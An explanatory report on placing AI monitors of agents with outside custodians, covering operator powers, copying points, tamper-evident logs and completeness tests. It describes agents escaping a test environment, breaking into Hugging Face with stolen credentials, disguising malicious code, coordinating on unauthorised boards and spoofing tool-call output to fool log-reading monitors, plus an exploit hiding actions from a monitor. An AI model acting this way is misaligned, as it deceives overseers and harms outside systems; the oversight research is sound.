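# Third-party custody of AI monitors and the confidentiality of the operator

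## What does it mean to put an AI monitor in outside hands?

An AI monitor is software, usually itself an AI model, that reads the inputs, reasoning and actions of another AI system and flags the suspicious ones. Companies mostly use monitors on AI agents, which carry out long tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, with little human supervision. The organisation that runs the agents (the operator) normally runs the monitor too. Under third-party custody, an outside body such as an auditor or a regulator (the custodian) hosts the monitor, holds the record of what the agents did, or does both.

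The question became practical in 2026. In July, internal models at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they did not run on the evaluations involved, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. By November, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) were describing monitors as the main oversight of agents deployed inside AI companies in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, and noting that developers often build them from their own internal models. So one company tends to own the agent, the monitor and the machines they run on, and it also decides which agents the monitor can read.

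### What a monitor reads and what it produces

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent receives a prompt and some files, and it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. It then issues tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a file or fetch a web page, and it receives the results. After perhaps hundreds of these steps, it returns an answer. A monitor reads the transcript, which records all of this in order.

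Some parties can collect the data a monitor needs more easily than others. Chan pointed out in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary of a 2024 paper, that the company running an agent tends to have access to all of its inputs and outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests that reach that tool. When several firms each supply part of a system, there may be nobody who has all the data. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check the identities and credit histories of new clients, where the data a monitor would need is held by several organisations that do not share it.

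How much of the transcript the monitor gets matters a good deal. Charnock and colleagues cite a test by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit that evaluates AI models) in which access to the agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. The gain lasts only while the written reasoning reflects what the model then does. For this reason, the *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises against training models to make their reasoning "look nice" and declines to recommend that developers publish the reasoning. Publication could give developers a reason to tidy the text, but this concern probably applies only weakly to a custodian who reads it in confidence.

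A monitor typically outputs a score for how suspicious a stretch of transcript looks, and a score above some threshold triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms, so the catch rate alone is a poor measure of a monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI account for both by multiplying the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags by the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags transcripts by coin flip gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything gets zero because it leaves no harmless transcripts alone.

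At the frontier companies, human reviewers read the activity that a monitor flags, judge whether it is concerning and choose a response, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. But additional automatic filters can discard a flagged transcript before a reviewer sees it. Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that its staff construct to contain harmful actions. It has reported how often the monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged ones reach a person, which is the number an outsider would most want.

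*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "silent monitoring" during tests, in which the monitor sits outside the agent's control loop and reports to human overseers through a separate channel. This is because an agent that receives the findings may work out that someone is watching and change its behaviour. An alert may lead only to closer observation, with shutdown reserved for conditions that the evaluators set beforehand. The drawback is that the findings do not correct the agent's behaviour directly.

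### Before the action or after it

Inline monitoring checks an action before the system carries it out, so that a program or a person can stop it. For example, a system might hold a payment above a set amount until the user approves it. Offline monitoring reviews the record after the action, anywhere from seconds to days later. Even a monitor that follows a live stream two seconds behind the agent is offline, because the command has already run. People use the phrase "real-time monitoring" for both kinds, which obscures the difference.

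Inline checks work best on clear violations that a program can judge quickly. Some harm becomes recognisable only long after the event, or only across many steps that each look innocent, and a monitor needs the stored record to detect it. Offline review provides this wider view, but with a delay. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A monitor reading the log a few minutes behind might have shortened that exposure, but could not have prevented it.

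Developers combine live and offline monitoring. GovAI describes the monitoring of internal agents as offline, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab that has a pipeline for monitoring internal coding agents while they work, a separate offline channel, and blocking classifiers for the most autonomous uses. The lab's main monitor is a model of frontier capability, set to its maximum reasoning effort in some deployments, so monitoring can require a model as capable as the one doing the work.

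An outside custodian running an offline monitor needs only a copy of the traffic, so the operator's agents keep working even when the custodian's machines are down. With an inline monitor, every action the monitor checks has to pass through the custodian.

### Four parts that can sit with different parties

"Outside hands" is ambiguous because a monitor is not one object. It has at least four parts, and each can belong to somebody else.

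One part of the monitor that an outsider can control is the software, which includes the model, its instructions and the alert threshold. Whoever writes the instructions decides what counts as suspicious. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a proposal with a working prototype, points out that the same classifier can look for the synthesis of biological weapons or for political affiliation, depending on the description it is given, and that the people whose messages it reads cannot see that description. An outsider who writes the instructions therefore needs oversight too.

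The computer that runs the monitor can also be in outside hands. Its owner can usually switch the monitor off, limit its processing power or read the data in its memory. The owner need not have written the software. Chan suggested, for example, that when users run agents on rented machines, the cloud company could do some of the monitoring.

Custody also covers the stored record and the keys that decrypt it. If the record is encrypted, a party can hold it without being able to read it. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes one scheme in which an AI company stores its customers' encrypted conversation logs on its own disks but has no key, so it cannot read them.

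Finally, there is the right to receive alerts. For serious findings from outside assessors, Charnock and colleagues list several possible recipients: a senior employee responsible for safety, the board of directors or another oversight body, or a government agency. The same choice arises with a monitor's alerts. A custodian could host everything and send alerts only to the operator, which could then ignore them. Or the operator could host everything and automatically send a copy of each alert to a regulator that never sees the underlying traffic. Both arrangements give an outside party some role, but they protect against quite different failures.

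### Four arrangements

Out of the many possible combinations, four cover most of what people have tried or proposed.

| Arrangement | Software | Computer | Record and keys | Alerts go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator; visitors see what their terms allow |
| Mirroring | Custodian | Custodian | Operator keeps the original, custodian holds a copy | Custodian, then whomever the terms name |
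| Reading in place | Outsider | Outsider, or a machine on the operator's site | Operator | Outsider |
| Sealed machine | Both sides agree on it in advance | Either side may own it; neither can read inside | Encrypted; the machine holds the key | Whomever both sides agreed on |

Currently, the operator hosts everything, and embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's premises and systems under agreed terms, come in to test it. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to attack part of its monitoring. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the two groups that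 it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI announced a larger round with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These visitors examine the monitor but do not run it, so all four parts stay with the operator.

Mirroring goes furthest in the other direction. The operator sends the custodian a copy of the agents' inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool calls without holding up the originals, and the custodian runs its own monitor on the copy. There appears to be no public case of a frontier AI company doing this with its full live traffic. The custodian also needs a suitable monitor before any data moves. If the best available monitors derive from the developers' own internal models, the custodian must either ask for one of those models, which are themselves closely held, or use a different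 and perhaps weaker one.

Reading in place means that an outsider runs the monitor while the operator keeps the record. The nearest example is the inquiry by METR and Redwood into the Hugging Face break-in, though that was a one-off investigation, not a standing monitor. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they used AI agents to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries from OpenAI. They had to ask how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. The weakness of this arrangement is that the outsider controls the analysis but depends on the operator for the data.

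Running the monitor on a sealed machine is meant to avoid the choice between trusting the operator and trusting the custodian. The monitor runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Only outputs that both sides approved beforehand are released. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) listed "automated auditors" separately from in-house auditors and suggested that they could catch prohibited activity while preserving privacy. This arrangement still requires trust in the hardware and the monitoring model, which may not be warranted.

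### A running example

To compare the trade-offs, suppose a developer runs 10,000 coding agents for its own internal work, and each produces 10 million tokens a day. A token is the unit in which language models handle text, and it is somewhat shorter than an average English word. The developer copies all of this traffic to a custodian, which runs a monitor over it. These numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and they do not describe an actual company.

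Together the agents produce 10,000 × 10 million = 100 billion tokens a day. If we also assume roughly four bytes a token, that is about 400 gigabytes of plain text, not counting the files and web pages the agents read. No human staff could read more than a small fraction of it, so the custodian's staff would see mainly what the monitor showed them.

An outside custodian may have to read the operator's confidential material to investigate an alert. Suppose an agent assigned to fix a test copies access credentials to a place where they don't belong. The custodian receives a copy of the agent's transcript, the score passes the threshold, and an analyst opens the file. To tell whether this was theft or a clumsy but innocent fix, the analyst has to read the text around the flagged line. That text includes unreleased source code, the agent's reasoning about why an experiment failed, and perhaps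 a customer's conversation that the agent loaded while looking for the bug.

Developers hesitate to share confidential material even with outside evaluators working on their own premises. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic gave six METR evaluators access close to that of its own staff in October 2026, but withheld customer data, legally privileged exchanges and, in general, the architecture of its models. The company feared leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other firms. A mirrored stream from 10,000 agents would send some of this material off the premises every day.

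A monitor that is independent of the operator needs access to the traffic, but the operator and its users want to limit that access.

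## Which of the operator's powers over a monitor does outside hosting remove?

An operator that hosts its own monitor can weaken it in at least six ways. It can withhold some of the traffic, give the monitor too little computing power to read everything, or change its instructions, alert threshold or underlying model. It can also filter or delay the alerts, cut the budget, or ignore the alerts it receives. An operator could do any of these without bad intent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which suggests that one person's mistake can weaken a safeguard.

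Moving the monitor to a custodian takes away some of these powers and barely touches others.

### Compute and configuration

Control over the monitor's compute looks like the power that outside hosting most clearly removes. If the custodian runs the monitor on its own machines, the operator can't slow it down to free up chips for other work. But an outsider can easily end up depending on the operator's computers. When staff from METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited them to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on their second visit and 400 million on their third.

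The agents of the developer in the running example produce 100 billion tokens a day, so a monitor has to read about 69 million tokens a minute to keep up. At 40 million a minute it would read only 58% of the traffic, while at 180 million it could read everything about two and a half times. OpenAI raised the limits when the investigators asked, but it could have refused.

If the custodian writes the monitor's instructions and sets its threshold, the operator also loses control of the configuration and can no longer raise the threshold after a week of false alarms. The choice of model is harder to take away from the operator. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block requests that look like hacking, interfered with the investigators' analysis until OpenAI gave them a version without the classifiers.

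GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but they were not confident they would have caught one.

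Outside hosting removes the operator's control over the monitor's compute and configuration only if the custodian has its own machines and a model that the operator can't restrict or withdraw. A custodian that rents the operator's best model gets a more capable monitor but leaves the operator with some of that control.

### Coverage: 133 million chats without a classifier

Outside hosting does little to reduce the operator's control over the monitor's inputs. The operator's systems make the copy of the transcripts that the monitor reads, so the operator decides, sometimes without noticing, which agents, days and parts of the transcript to include.

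In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges on these platforms during that time. A software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual review process received nothing from these chats.

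Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web does not report how the company first noticed the gap, but says that Anthropic then ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that a person had sent in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that other, similar faults were now more likely to exist.

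Outside review did not catch the problem. Anthropic published an earlier risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated AI research, which was unrelated to the contractor platforms. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk anywhere in the report, so a reviewer who read all of it would probably have missed the gap too.

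Whether an outside monitor would have noticed depends on where in the system Anthropic made the copy. If the copy came from the logs, the flag would have cut it off as well, and the custodian would have received nothing from the contractor platforms and had no reason to expect anything. If Anthropic copied requests as they entered the system, before the flag took effect, the custodian's own classifier would have read the chats.

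A simpler arrangement might also have worked, in which the custodian received only two daily totals, one for the requests that the models answered and one for the requests that the classifiers checked. A difference of 400,000 a day would be hard to explain away. But the first total would have to include the contractor platforms, and a company that had left those platforms out of its own risk report could easily have left them out of its agreement with the custodian. An outside monitor would most likely have missed the gap unless somebody had separately proved that the copy was complete.

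### What the Hugging Face investigators received

The investigation at OpenAI is the best public evidence of how even a cooperative operator's choice of data affects outsiders. OpenAI set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July 2026. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for about whether the benchmark that the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Both matters were out of scope, as was the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

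The investigators also couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset.

OpenAI originally planned a single visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is a reasonable way to find the worst cases, but it can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had constructed the datasets, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. They returned on 15 and 16 August and received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board.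 Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300.

Both extra visits led the investigators to significantly expand and revise their report. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a collective project, but on the third visit they learned it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated hundreds of others.

They could also estimate how much was still missing, because both the message board and the transcripts recorded the same events. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the dataset captured only a bit over 90% of it because many transcripts had small gaps. A custodian that received only transcripts could not make this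 comparison.

OpenAI seems to have been forthcoming. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary. Even so, they needed two more visits to get a reasonably complete dataset, which OpenAI did not have to offer. A less willing operator could have stopped at 285 transcripts, which would have made the first report final.

### Alerts, money and the power to do nothing

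A custodian that hosts the monitor sees each alert before the operator can filter or delay it. This helps only if the custodian is allowed to report the alert to someone other than the operator.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face investigators' public report, except the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30. Readers had some protection because the public report began with a statement of whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions. A custodian could ask for a similar protection, such as the right to publish how many alerts it had sent and how many it could not discuss.

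Moving the monitor to an outside host does not change who pays for it. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. An operator that can decline to renew an arrangement therefore has some influence over the custodian even if it pays nothing.

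Finally, the operator can ignore alerts. A custodian that reviews a copy of the traffic cannot stop an agent, so the operator can leave the agent running after any number of alerts. Anthropic's August report contains a mild example of an operator overriding an objection. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether a draft of the report omitted or misrepresented anything. Mythos 5 objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident when it could have published an abstracted version. According to The Next Web, Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out.

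Sending alerts to an outside recipient makes it harder for the operator to ignore them in private, but the recipient still has to act. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

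The table shows whether outside hosting removes each power and which terms an agreement would still need. It also includes a seventh power, switching the monitor off unnoticed, which overlaps with the other six.

| Operator's power | After a custodian becomes the host | What the agreement would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the monitor reads | Stays with the operator | A list of the systems that the copy must cover, and a way to check that it is complete |
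| Limiting its compute | Passes to the custodian if it has its own machines | A guaranteed capacity wherever the operator supplies the machines or the model |
| Setting its prompt, threshold and model version | Passes to the custodian, except for a model that the operator controls | Notice before the operator changes or withdraws that model |
| Filtering or delaying its alerts | Custodian sees the alerts first, but the operator may still control who else does | An outside recipient and a deadline |
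| Paying for it | Unchanged | Funding that the operator can't cut at will |
| Ignoring it and leaving the agents running | Stays with the operator, but is harder to hide if alerts also go elsewhere | A duty to respond, or an authority that can order a stop |
| Switching it off unnoticed | Mostly removed, though the operator can still cut the feed | A rule that an unexplained gap counts as an alert |

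### What a second monitor on the same feed can add

Suppose the custodian has its own machines and may report to a regulator, but receives exactly the traffic that the operator's monitor already reads. Its monitor may not catch anything the operator's misses. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, Mahran (2026) works out when a second monitor can help.

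The argument starts by sorting everything an agent might do into groups of situations that the monitor cannot tell apart. The monitor must therefore give the same verdict for every situation in a group. Mahran calls this sorting the monitor's partition. Several monitors together can distinguish two situations if at least one of them can.

Write oᵢ(s) for what monitor i perceives in situation s, and suppose that n monitors are already running. Adding another one increases what they can jointly distinguish if and only if there are two situations, s and t, for which:

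- oᵢ(s) = oᵢ(t) for every existing monitor i, and
- oₙ₊₁(s) ≠ oₙ₊₁(t) for the new one.

The new monitor has to separate at least one pair that none of the others separates. A second monitor that draws the same distinctions as the first adds nothing.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents had successfully spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts, so that the log showed a command with output it had not produced. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the log showed "SPOOFTEST", which came from a hidden process. All the spoofing the investigators found was small in scale and easy to spot. But if an agent had faked the expected output perfectly, no monitor that read only the log could have told whether the command had run, whoever hosted the monitor. A record of network connections from a separate machine might show whether it had.

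Mahran proves a related result about agents that control one source of evidence, such as their own written reasoning. If the evaluator checks that source against others the agent can't influence, the agent can use it to hide only differences that all the others miss. This gives a custodian reason to ask for a different kind of record before paying for a second reading of the kind it already has.

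The argument doesn't show that every monitor on a shared feed is redundant. Two different models may notice different things in the same text, and so may one model with two sets of instructions. But they can't recover a difference that the feed has lost. The theory also doesn't establish whether a monitor that can distinguish two transcripts will flag the right one. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so even an identical monitor might catch something on a second reading. Mahran's model accommodates this by counting the random seed as part of the input, but it doesn't measure how much a second reading is worth to a custodian.

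An identical monitor run by an outside custodian is still useful when the operator's monitor is off. It adds nothing while both are running, but when the operator's monitor is off, only the custodian's can tell situations apart. If each monitor were off 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be off together only 0.25% of the time.

The operator could also stop the outside monitor by cutting the feed, but the custodian would see the traffic stop. If the operator changed a setting on its own server, perhaps only a few employees would ever see it. Partial cuts are harder for the custodian to notice, because dropping one platform out of twenty may reduce the total traffic by no more than a quiet day does. The 0.25% figure is also far too optimistic if a single fault disables both the internal monitor and the copy, as Anthropic's flag might have done.

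### The case for leaving the monitor with the operator

Insiders know what the agents are supposed to be doing. The Hugging Face investigators were experienced outsiders studying a single incident on the premises, but they still spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers to understand it and the datasets. An OpenAI researcher also helped them check 18.8 million other entries from the system the agents had used as a message board and confirm that these did not look like intentional messages. A custodian watching thousands of unrelated tasks from elsewhere would have much less context for each one, and would probably either raise more false alarms or keep asking insiders for explanations.

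The operator can also fix things faster. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the classifiers that block biology-related requests. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. A custodian could not have done that, because it can't revoke the operator's keys. But the access had been open for several weeks by then, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. An outside monitor might help detect such access sooner.

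Other evidence suggests that insiders can be slow to notice problems. In its August report, Anthropic relied partly on its own monitoring to argue that it would detect serious misbehaviour. thezvi objected that the company had failed to notice its models hacking real websites in three incidents during evaluations. Anthropic found them only in a large retrospective review, which it began after the events at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter to the company, US Representative Casar's office (2026) asked what the review's 141,006 runs had covered and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

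Tuning is perhaps the strongest argument for leaving a monitor with the operator. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote a classifier's rules, asked internal and external experts for feedback, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic then verified that it still generally triggered on harmful content while allowing more harmless biology. An operator sees far more of its users' ordinary requests than an outsider would, so it is better placed to find false alarms.

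However, an operator that can make a monitor trigger less often can also weaken it, and an outsider may not be able to tell which has happened. One compromise would let the operator propose changes and have the custodian test them on a fixed set of harmful transcripts before accepting them. The operator would contribute what it knows about false alarms, but it could no longer loosen the monitor alone.

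These points favour keeping an internal monitor but don't count much against running a second one outside. They do suggest that the custodian will have to ask insiders what its alerts mean. An employee who says a suspicious transfer was only a routine backup may well be right, but if the custodian can't check the explanation, the operator has regained some of its power to filter alerts.

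## How does traffic reach the outside monitor, and how can the monitor tell that the copy is complete?

A custodian can monitor only the traffic that somebody copies to it. The path of one request from a coding agent in the running example shows where an operator could make the copy. The agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, puts together a prompt and sends it towards the model. The request travels over network cables to a gateway, a server that checks where the request came from and forwards it to a machine with a free chip. After the model replies, another system may store a log of the exchange.

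The operator can copy the request at any of these points, and the choice affects what the custodian receives.

| Copying point | What the copy contains | Who controls it | What encryption hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's harness | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results, with the agent's task | The team that runs the agent | Nothing |
| A gateway | Requests to the model and its replies | Whoever runs the gateway, normally the operator | Nothing, if the gateway decrypts requests to route them |
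| A passive tap on a network cable | Every packet on that cable | Whoever has physical access to the cable | The content, but not the addresses, sizes or timing |
| Stored logs | Whatever the operator's settings keep | The operator | Nothing, if the operator supplies the keys |

### Harness, gateway, log or cable

The harness can provide the most informative copy because it holds the task each agent is working on, which a monitor needs to judge an odd-looking command. But the monitor usually has nothing to check that copy against. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents, and in all of them only the harness wrote the record. They also asked AI models and a panel of people to read records of agents' runs, including some the researchers had altered. Even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations.

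If the operator makes the copy at a gateway, the team that runs the agent no longer controls the copy. A model usually keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the conversation each time, including the results of earlier tool calls. The gateway's copy therefore contains most of the transcript. It misses anything that happens without a call to the model, such as a background program that sends data after the agent has finished. It also misses traffic from any team that connects to the model directly. The custodian could run the gateway itself, but then the agents would stop whenever the gateway failed.

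Copying stored logs is probably the cheapest option, since the operator already has them and can send them later. But the custodian's copy will have every gap that the logs have, such as the one that Anthropic's software flag caused. Some customers have a zero data retention contract, in which the operator promises not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. For those customers, there may be no log to copy.

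A passive tap on an optical fibre copies everything on the cable by diverting part of the light into a second fibre. The operator's logging settings, including a flag like Anthropic's, would not affect the copy. The tap's main weakness is that the monitor cannot read encrypted traffic without the keys.

### Why a tap needs session keys

When two computers open an encrypted connection, they exchange numbers, and each combines what it receives with its own secret. Both arrive at the same session key, but someone who recorded the exchange can't feasibly calculate it. The computers use the key to encrypt everything they send afterwards, and normally discard it when the connection closes. A tap on the cable between them therefore captures only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data. In current protocols, even the server's long-term private key would not decrypt the recording, because the server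 uses that key only to prove its identity.

The custodian could still use the ciphertext to count the connections, see when they took place and estimate how much data they carried. If the cable carried twice as much data as the mirrored traffic could account for, the custodian would have good reason to ask why.

To read the content, the custodian needs either a tap at a point where the operator has already decrypted the traffic, or the session keys. If it gets the keys immediately, it can monitor the traffic live, but anyone who steals the keys can read the traffic too. If the operator sends the keys only after each connection has closed, they are less dangerous, but monitoring is delayed. Either way, the operator could fail to supply some of the keys, though the custodian would at least notice because it would have ciphertext it couldn't decrypt.

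### Numbering and chaining the records

The operator can number the records wherever it makes the copy. If the custodian receives records 4,016, 4,017 and 4,019, it knows that 4,018 is missing. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for recording what groups of agents do, keeps a separate count for each channel, such as calls to the model, calls to tools and messages between agents, so a gap also shows which kind of record is missing. However, a record that disappears before it gets a number leaves no gap, so the guarantee of completeness covers only the channels that pass through the recorders.

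Hash chains protect records against later changes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data gives a completely different hash. In a chain, the hash of each record also depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ)

Here, H is the hash function, n is the sequence number and rₙ is the record. If the operator alters record 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, uses such a chain and can report where it first breaks.

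An operator that controls the whole log can rewrite a record and recompute the rest of the chain so that it still looks valid. To detect this, the custodian needs a hash from before the change. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so receiving the latest one every minute would take only about 46 kilobytes a day.

Neither technique can show that the operator recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing or chaining can guarantee completeness. Suppose an agent's log contains two emails, both of which a person approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent an unapproved third email that the log omits. The log is identical and its signatures are valid in both cases, so no test based only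 on the log can tell them apart.

### Comparing the copy with another record

To check for omissions, the custodian needs a second record that the people who keep the first one can't alter. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. Checking each gateway email against the log reveals the one that the log left out. The reverse check would reveal any email in the log that the agent never sent.

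The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its normal path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account, and the mismatch doesn't show which. A custodian that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon falsely accuse the operator.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping a second record. Zhao reports a test from *Hearsay* in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers had introduced, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them. But the outside log recorded what passed between the harness and the model, so it would be less useful in a company where some traffic took another route.

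Billing data could also serve as a second record of traffic. A developer that charges customers by the token has a strong reason to count tokens accurately, so a custodian could compare the number billed with the number it received. Internal agents may not generate bills, although some companies charge their cost to each team's budget. The custodian would have to check that the two counts come from separate systems. If the billing system takes its numbers from the same logs as the mirror, a fault in those logs will remove the same traffic from both counts.

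Traffic is harder to leave out of records of computer use, because every token takes some computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers what its chips did and lets outsiders verify the entries. The data centre then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

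In the running example, suppose one chip can generate 2,000 tokens a second, or about 173 million a day. The agents' 100 billion tokens would then take about 580 chips. If the developer had assigned 900 chips to this work, the custodian could ask what the other 320 were doing. There may be an innocent explanation, since chips spend time idle and long prompts slow them down. With this kind of accounting, the custodian could notice that a third of the traffic was missing, but would be unlikely to notice a missing 1%.

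The custodian must also know how many chips were running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest estimating this number with sensors such as power meters, so that the custodian doesn't have to rely on the operator's figures. They list both the sensors and the modelling needed to interpret the readings as open research problems.

### Test requests

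The custodian can also test the copy directly by sending requests as a customer would and checking whether they appear in the mirrored traffic. A request that gets a reply but never appears there is evidence that the copy is incomplete.

If the copy loses a share p of the traffic at random, the probability that at least one of n test requests goes missing is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the mirror is missing 1% of traffic, each test request has a 99% chance of appearing in it. The chance that all 300 appear is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test has about a 95% chance of revealing the loss. That chance doesn't depend on total traffic, so 300 requests work as well for a billion conversations as for a million. To have the same chance of detecting a loss of 0.1%, the custodian would have to send about 3,000 requests.

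Real losses are often not random. If traffic is steady and the copy fails for 14 minutes a day, it also loses about 1% of the traffic. A custodian that sent all 300 requests within one hour would probably miss the failure. If it sent one roughly every five minutes throughout the day, two or three would fall within the 14 minutes.

The calculation also assumes that the operator can't recognise the custodian's test requests. An operator that could would be able to make sure that those requests always reached the mirror. Researchers who check whether companies serve the AI model they advertise have the same problem. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed queries and send only those to the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) raises the same concern about companies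 that resell access to models.

Test requests therefore need to look like normal use and come from accounts that look normal. This is fairly easy for a chatbot, where a custodian can ask ordinary questions and later search the copy for the exact wording. It is much harder for coding agents, whose normal tasks may take hours and involve a whole code repository.

### Why the test fails for internal traffic

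Test requests can reveal losses only on the routes they take. Suppose 40% of a developer's traffic comes from customers and 60% from its own staff and agents, and the copy includes all the customer traffic but none of the internal traffic. If the custodian sends 300 test requests as a customer, all 300 will appear in the copy, so the test has no chance of revealing the missing 60%. If the same share of traffic had been lost at random across both routes, the test would almost certainly have revealed it.

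With separate routes, the probability of detecting a gap becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ¹ × (1 − p₂)ⁿ² × …

Each route has its own loss rate and its own number of tests. A route with no tests doesn't affect the formula's result, however much traffic it loses. If a custodian sends 3,000 requests as a customer instead of 300, it will be more certain that the copy of customer traffic is complete, but it will learn nothing new about internal traffic.

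All 10,000 agents in the running example are internal, so an outside custodian has no ordinary way to test them. The developer would have to let the custodian set up some agents of its own, and would know which ones they were unless it limited that information to very few people. Embedded evaluators could perhaps submit tasks from staff accounts, but those accounts may also be easy to identify.

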